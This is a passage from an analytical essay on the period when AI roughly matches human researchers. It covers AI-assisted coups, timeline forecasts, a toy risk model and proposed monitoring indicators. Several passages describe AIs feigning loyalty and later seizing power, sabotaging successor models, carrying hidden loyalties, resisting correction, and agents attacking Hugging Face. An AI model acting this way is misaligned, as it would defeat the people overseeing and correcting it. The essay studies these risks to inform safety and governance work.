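Forethought replies that plotters don't need a whole army. It gives three cases in which tiny forces overthrew governments: 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene, out of fear, confusion or sympathy. A few thousand loyal robots might be enough in similar circumstances. Forethought also expects military competition to speed up automation, since a country that fell behind could lose a war.

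These cases are a poor guide to the countries that lead in AI. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, as Forethought notes, and ten soldiers couldn't take over the United States. The slow arrival of robots is probably the best reason to doubt that a few people could seize a large country by force during the intermediate regime.

A leader could begin taking power gradually well before robots replace soldiers, because gradual methods rely on office work. Elected leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland weakened the checks on their power from inside the political system, without automated armies. AI at parity with human researchers could help such a leader find legal loopholes, produce propaganda and replace civil servants who object. Nobody would have to intend a coup at the start. A government might automate its offices to save money, and a later leader would inherit a civil service that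 never refuses orders.

### When obedience is part of the danger

Holden Karnofsky's argument about takeover depends on AIs working together against people, whereas the arguments about coups depend on AIs that obey, at least until the coup is over. Amodei separates the two dangers by asking what a national security adviser should fear from his "country of geniuses". One danger is that the geniuses have hostile aims of their own, and another is that a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it.

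Training AI to follow instructions reliably would reduce the first danger but not the second, which it could make worse. Obviously unreliable AIs are of little use to someone plotting to seize power. If alignment research made AIs dependable enough to run a company, it would also make them dependable enough to help the company's chief executive do so, unless developers trained them to refuse.

Forethought wants developers to train AIs to follow the law, to reject orders that would help a coup, and to refuse to insert hidden loyalties into models. The last rule is hard to apply because researchers who study how to detect hidden loyalties have to build models that have them, and the AI may be unable to tell their request from a plotter's. Forethought suggests logging such work for later review, or requiring several people to approve it.

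Letting AIs refuse orders can make it harder for a few people to seize power, but it creates another risk. A military AI that rejects a command it judges illegal does what a good officer would do, if its judgement is sound. But if its values are subtly wrong, the same independence could let it resist people who are trying to correct it. A partial solution is to let the AI decline to act but never resist being switched off. For autonomous weapons, Forethought proposes a human-controlled off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. But whoever controls the switch could also disable AIs that refuse to support a coup, so several people would have to share control of it.

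Putting all advanced AI development into one national project involves a similar trade-off. A single project could protect its models better against theft, and it might take more time over safety because it would have no domestic rivals. Both would reduce the chance that AIs escape or that a rushed company deploys a dangerous model. But a single project would remove the competitors whose models could check it, and would give its director and the head of state more power than any company executive has now.

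In other situations both risks rise together. A company that replaces its researchers with AIs loses people who might have noticed AIs sabotaging a successor or refused an executive's order to corrupt it. Secrecy and haste also make both kinds of plot easier. Measures against these shared causes can therefore reduce both risks. An audit for hidden aims in an AI is useful whether a person put them there or they arose by accident in training. Employing enough human researchers to understand and question the work also helps with both, although the company then loses some of the speed that made AI labour attractive.

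A coup could also lead directly to an AI takeover. Anyone who seizes power with AIs has to put them in important positions and remove the people who might object, and those people could also have kept watch on the AIs. Forethought considers the possibility that the AIs only pretend to be loyal, so that the coup succeeds at first but the AIs later take power from the person they helped.

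## Forecasts and surveys: how the intermediate regime changes estimates of risk

Forecasts of advanced AI usually give a single year, often for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. At least two dates matter for the dangers of the intermediate regime: when AIs begin to match human researchers and when they far surpass them. Few forecasters give both, and they disagree partly because they are dating different events.

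### How the milestone changes the date

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence roughly when she expected AI research to reach her three thresholds. She expected adequacy, the point at which AIs could make some progress without people, within a couple of years. Parity, when losing the AIs would hurt research more than losing the humans, might come a couple of years later. She thought supremacy, when removing the humans would raise output, would follow within a year of parity, because at parity AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

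Cotra's median for research parity was early 2030, as Ryan Greenblatt reports in his Redwood Research post on large software tasks. Her median for parity in AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, was mid-2032. She expected the AIs resulting from research supremacy to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, passing all three thresholds in production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

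She also warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her own dates are an example. Counted from early 2026, research adequacy was about two years away, research parity about four, and production parity more than six.

In March 2026, Greenblatt gave later median dates, early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also covers winning wars. He gave research parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation perhaps a 26% chance by the same date. He defined full automation as the point where firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. The two percentages are close because he expected little time between the milestones.

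Definitions matter even more in surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before, so the results are a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

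Better definitions wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Extending the trends

Many of the forecasts with shorter timelines extrapolate a past trend. Chan and colleagues note that METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They project the faster trend forward and conclude that by mid-2028 AIs could complete tasks that take an expert several months, which would include many research projects.

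A rough calculation shows how much depends on the doubling time. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was at least 16 hours. Twenty-five months later, in June 2028, the horizon would be:

| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | About 5,200 hours, or two and a half working years |
| 4 months | About 1,200 hours, or seven working months |
| 7 months | About 190 hours, or just over one working month |

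Chan and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds if the trend slows somewhat, but not if it returns to its original pace. It also applies only to tasks like METR's. In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that horizons were around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He thought they were two or three times shorter for tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. By these estimates, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on ordinary company work.

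AI Futures Project tried to avoid this problem in August 2026 by extrapolating *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If that excess doubles every *d* months, the time until uplift rises from *u*₀ to a target *u*₁ is

*t* = *d* × log₂((*u*₁ − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1))

The forecast milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, assumed a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028.

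The estimate's weak point is its starting value. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of the results from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With that starting value, the growth would take about 44 months, moving the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest an earlier date. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. He lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the second survey was about an unusually strong model, and then to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

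The group also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them.

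### The updates of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their dates sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, five days after the report. They calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put the real speed-up five months ahead of the one in AI 2027, a detailed scenario that members of the group had published in April 2025. In August they had judged that events were moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

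All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The term roughly means that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Brendan Halstead's change was larger. In August his model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought that was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Three months later he thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive two years sooner. Forecasts that move this much in three months depend heavily on a few pieces of evidence, in this case mainly METR's uncertain estimate for a single company. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they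 doubt any would undermine the main conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but not their full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He advises people to have plans that work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later, since a plan that assumes 2027 could fail if they come later.

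In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that AIs can handle only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October, the length of task that AIs completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend implied. Greenblatt saw a similar gap in March but didn't think it was growing quickly, whereas Naam says it widens every month.

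Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve on an index of mostly well-specified tasks, while Naam looked at how much messy work AIs finish at two other companies. Models could improve twice as fast on the index while their ability to manage a vague project grew slowly. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic had not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. As a result, the best evidence for and against very short timelines comes from different companies.

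### Which forecasts date the regime

Research adequacy is the earliest sensible start for the intermediate regime, because before then AIs stall without people. Research parity falls inside the regime, and research supremacy comes near its end. By Cotra's estimates, the regime would last about three years if it starts at adequacy and about one if at parity.

None of these milestones corresponds exactly to per-instance parity, because they also depend on how many instances a developer can run. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is especially ambiguous, because a large workforce of fairly good AIs could meet the firing test in the middle of the regime, but if each instance must also match the best human's research judgement, the milestone comes near the end of the regime.

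| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Start, end or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, early 2026 | Research adequacy | By about 2028 | Earliest start |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Research parity | Early 2030 | Inside the regime |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Research supremacy | Within a year of parity | Near the end |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Production parity | Mid-2032 | Neither; after the end |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Research parity | Early 2031 | Inside the regime |
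| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Start, if coding is what limits research |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Neither; a level of task difficulty |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Inside the regime or near the end |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | After the end |
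| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Neither; depends on adoption |

Kokotajlo's date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved his median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029.

The forecasts also make different assumptions about policy. Since August, AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Greenblatt mostly ignores aggressive attempts to slow AI but includes ordinary regulatory obstacles. If companies or governments slow development, these forecasts could be too early even if they are right about the technology.

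### Why the length can't be read off the medians

Greenblatt explains that subtracting the median forecast for one milestone from the median for a later one overstates how long the regime will last. The time to each milestone could turn out much longer than expected but not much shorter, and these long tails add up over successive stages.

In a hypothetical example, AI development has two stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median length of each stage is one year. The chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median time to finish both is 11 years. Subtracting the first stage's median from the median for both suggests that the second stage lasts ten years, although it has a 60% chance of lasting only one.

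Greenblatt's own estimates show a milder version of this. One way to mark the end of the regime is the arrival of what he calls top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the top human experts at remote work. His median for it is about 3.5 years after his median for research parity, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the gap to be only about 1.75 years. He also thinks the gap will probably be shorter the earlier parity comes. The November updates therefore imply a shorter regime as well as an earlier one.

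AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the original scenario, put only four months between its median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, July 2027, and its median date for a superintelligent one, vastly better than the best human at AI research, November 2027. The forecast treated the step between them as 19 years of research at the human pace, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. It assumed that AI would multiply the pace of research by 25 at the start of this step and by 250 at the end. If the multiple stayed at 25, the 80% interval would correspond to a range from about a month to 15 years.

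The group's August 2026 model had a somewhat slower final stage because it accounted for developers having to train a new model before they benefit from most software improvements. Halstead further adjusted the time from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for steps nobody had thought of. He also capped the time at two, five or ten years in many simulations, because AIs that sped up chip production would make a very long wait less likely. These adjustments are guesses, but they address the length of this period, which matters here and which most forecasts leave out.

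### What a single date leaves out

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 with a 20% risk of catastrophe could describe two very different paths. AIs might match human researchers in 2027 and improve slowly for five years, or they might trail researchers until late 2031 and then overtake them within months. On the first path, most of the danger could come before 2032, while people still have ways to interrupt a takeover or a coup. On the second, the outcome depends almost entirely on what people have prepared by 2031.

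A single date also leads people to ignore danger that doesn't require AGI. Chan and colleagues note that AIs could be far better than humans at hacking or mathematics long before they are better at everything. An AI like this could give one state an advantage in cyberspace without meeting any definition of AGI in use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't reached any of the parity milestones in the table, yet they organised an attack by hundreds of instances.

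Incidents like that can reduce later risk if people have time to learn from them. If the regime lasts five years, a company might suffer several serious failures, discover the causes and change how it trains its models. If it lasts four months, investigators might not finish their first report before the next generation of AI arrives. A safety researcher can't use a forecast of the AGI date alone to estimate how many such lessons to expect.

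The time available to respond also differs between threats. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in cyberspace to keep pace in principle, since both can use AI, although slow human organisations may hold defenders back. Defence is harder in biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. If research speeds up tenfold and vaccine factories don't, the defenders fall behind even with the same AI.

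Legal and physical safeguards can also take years to set up. Suppose a country needs two years to pass a law on internal AI use and staff a regulator. If it starts when AIs reach research parity, the regulator will have one year to work in a three-year regime, but will open a year after a one-year regime has ended. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

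### A toy model of length and danger

A long intermediate regime gives people more time to make later AI safe, but also exposes them for longer to risks from the AIs they already have. A toy model with invented numbers shows how these effects trade off.

Let *T* be the length of the regime in years and *h* the yearly hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe (a takeover or an irreversible seizure of power) would occur during it. The chance of a catastrophe during the regime is

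1 − e^(−*hT*)

If the world gets through the regime, it faces the arrival of far more capable AI. With no time to prepare, the chance of a catastrophe then is 30%. Safety work reduces it as time passes:

0.3 × e^(−*T*/3)

The world avoids catastrophe only if it survives both periods, so the total risk is

1 − e^(−*hT*) × (1 − 0.3e^(−*T*/3))

| Length of the regime | Hazard of 2% a year | Hazard of 5% a year | Hazard of 10% a year |
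|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| 1 year | 23% | 25% | 29% |
| 2 years | 19% | 23% | 31% |
| 5 years | 15% | 27% | 43% |
| 10 years | 19% | 40% | 64% |

With an annual hazard of 2%, extending the regime from six months to five years cuts the total risk from 26% to 15%. With an annual hazard of 10%, the same extension raises it from 29% to 43%. Whether a slower transition is safer therefore depends on how dangerous each year of it would be.

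More time eventually becomes harmful in every column. At a hazard of 2% a year, the risk is lowest for a regime of about five years, and at 5%, for one of about two and a half. By then, most of the useful safety work is done, and each further year mainly adds exposure. If the hazard is above about 14% a year, even the first extra day increases the total risk. This break-even hazard is 0.1/0.7, because later danger initially falls by 10 percentage points a year and the chance of surviving the later period starts at 70%.

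The result also depends on how quickly safety work reduces the later danger. If it took ten years rather than three for that danger to fall to 37% of its starting value, the threshold would drop from 14% to about 4%. A longer regime would then help only if AIs of roughly human ability were quite safe. Safety work could be this slow if AIs proved much better at improving capabilities than at alignment research.

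In reality the hazard would change over time. It might fall as companies improve their monitoring, or rise as the AIs become more capable and more offices depend on them. It might also change differently for the two dangers. A few extra months could make a sudden seizure of power less likely by letting rivals catch up with a leading company, while ten extra years could give a government time to replace most of its soldiers and officials with obedient AIs.

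A five-year regime could also have very different effects on the total risk depending on why it lasts that long. If companies agree to pause and spend the time on safety, the hazard falls and the later danger shrinks quickly. If progress is slow only because ideas are hard to find, companies may use those years to install millions of agents throughout the economy.

### What forecasters say about the risk itself

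None of these forecasts gives separate probabilities of takeover or power concentration for the intermediate regime and the period after it. The survey dates that Sarma and colleagues discuss are for abilities and automation, so they don't provide these probabilities either.

The warnings of November 2026 come closest to a risk estimate for this regime, but they are tied to dates rather than to a level of AI. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz himself thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control over the future during 2027.

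These statements don't show whether the speakers have AIs of roughly human ability in mind. If AI went from below parity to superintelligence within a year, a takeover that year could involve AI at any of those levels. Two people could each put the chance of a takeover in 2027 at 10% and want different precautions, because one fears thousands of ordinary agents escaping and the other fears a single superhuman system.

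Forecasters could avoid this problem by asking about each period separately. Respondents would first estimate the chance of a catastrophe before AIs reach research supremacy, and then the chance afterwards if none has happened yet. They would answer once assuming the regime lasts six months and again assuming it lasts five years, with separate estimates for takeover and power concentration. The answers would still be opinions, but readers could see whether a respondent considers the regime dangerous in itself or mainly a chance to prepare for something worse.

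In a related proposal, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts in general would differ under different policies. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them much in deciding what to do, because they need to know whether a particular action would change that chance. For the intermediate regime, the most useful policies to ask about would be those that change its length and those that lower its yearly hazard.

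### What forecasters want to watch

A monthly indicator would reduce the need to guess dates years ahead. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the tasks that make up AI research. The original O\*NET, a database that economists use to study about 1,000 American jobs, describes computer scientists' work too broadly to show what AI has taken over. Epoch AI's version has more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and fixing problems as they appear, grouped into six categories. Epoch AI rated each task on the automation scale that Anthropic later used for its index.

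The ratings are subjective, and a simple average could mislead. If AIs fully automated every task except choosing what to study, the score would be close to its maximum, but research would still have to wait for people to make that choice. Some tasks could also disappear without being automated. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that AIs may not need to write memos for each other, and warns that they might do research in ways that look nothing like a human's work.

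Research judgement probably needs its own measure. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement on tasks with verifiable answers. If the result holds up, it would remove one of the main reasons for thinking AIs still trail researchers. But research judgement matters most where nobody can verify the answer quickly, and Greenblatt found earlier in the year that AIs were still poor at such work.

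Chan and colleagues ask governments to require regular reports from AI companies, a subject that Chan and four other researchers had taken up in March 2026 in a separate paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The reports would help with three questions:

- **Whether an intelligence explosion is likely.** Companies would report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much compute, data and long training runs hold them back.
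- **Whether one has begun.** They would report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast their algorithms are improving.
- **Whether people remain in control.** They would report how they oversee internal AIs, which important decisions those AIs influence, and any incidents.

The same share of automated research could mean very different levels of danger, depending on oversight. A company where AIs lead half the work and people inspect every change to the next model's training may be safer than one where AIs lead a quarter of it and nobody checks the changes. For the toy model, the figures on spending and pace help estimate how long the regime will last, and the figures on oversight help estimate the yearly hazard.

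Sarma and colleagues add the idea of a trigger, an observation that should make planners abandon assumptions about long timelines. A trigger is useful only if people agree beforehand how to measure it. One of their examples is AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help. By March 2026 Greenblatt had seen AIs do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects, after he spent an hour or two writing instructions. But the code was poor and he sometimes had to tell the AIs to keep going, so officials could argue about whether this trigger had been met. Another example is the automation of more than half of AI research. Anthropic's August figures were 26% counting only work that AI leads, and over 90% counting close collaboration too.

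Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AIs could survive without humans, but they would watch similar physical indicators. Cotra wants graphs of how good robotic hands are and how many humanoid robots factories make, and a study of how automated the chip maker TSMC already is. Lee would look at how much humanoid robots cost and how easily people can repair them. If specialised machines improve quickly but few humanoid robots appear, he would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots.

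Few of the proposed indicators measure power concentration directly. Useful additions would be the number of people who can give a company's AIs unmonitored orders, and the gap in ability between its internal models and those that outsiders can use. A company that had automated 90% of its research would have the same automation figures whether a hundred people shared control of the AIs or only three did.

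Frequent reporting will be hard to arrange voluntarily. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI develops quickly, but a company that publishes alarming numbers first may attract regulation and bad publicity while its competitors stay silent. They suggest standards that the whole industry adopts together, or agreements for companies to share the figures with a government.
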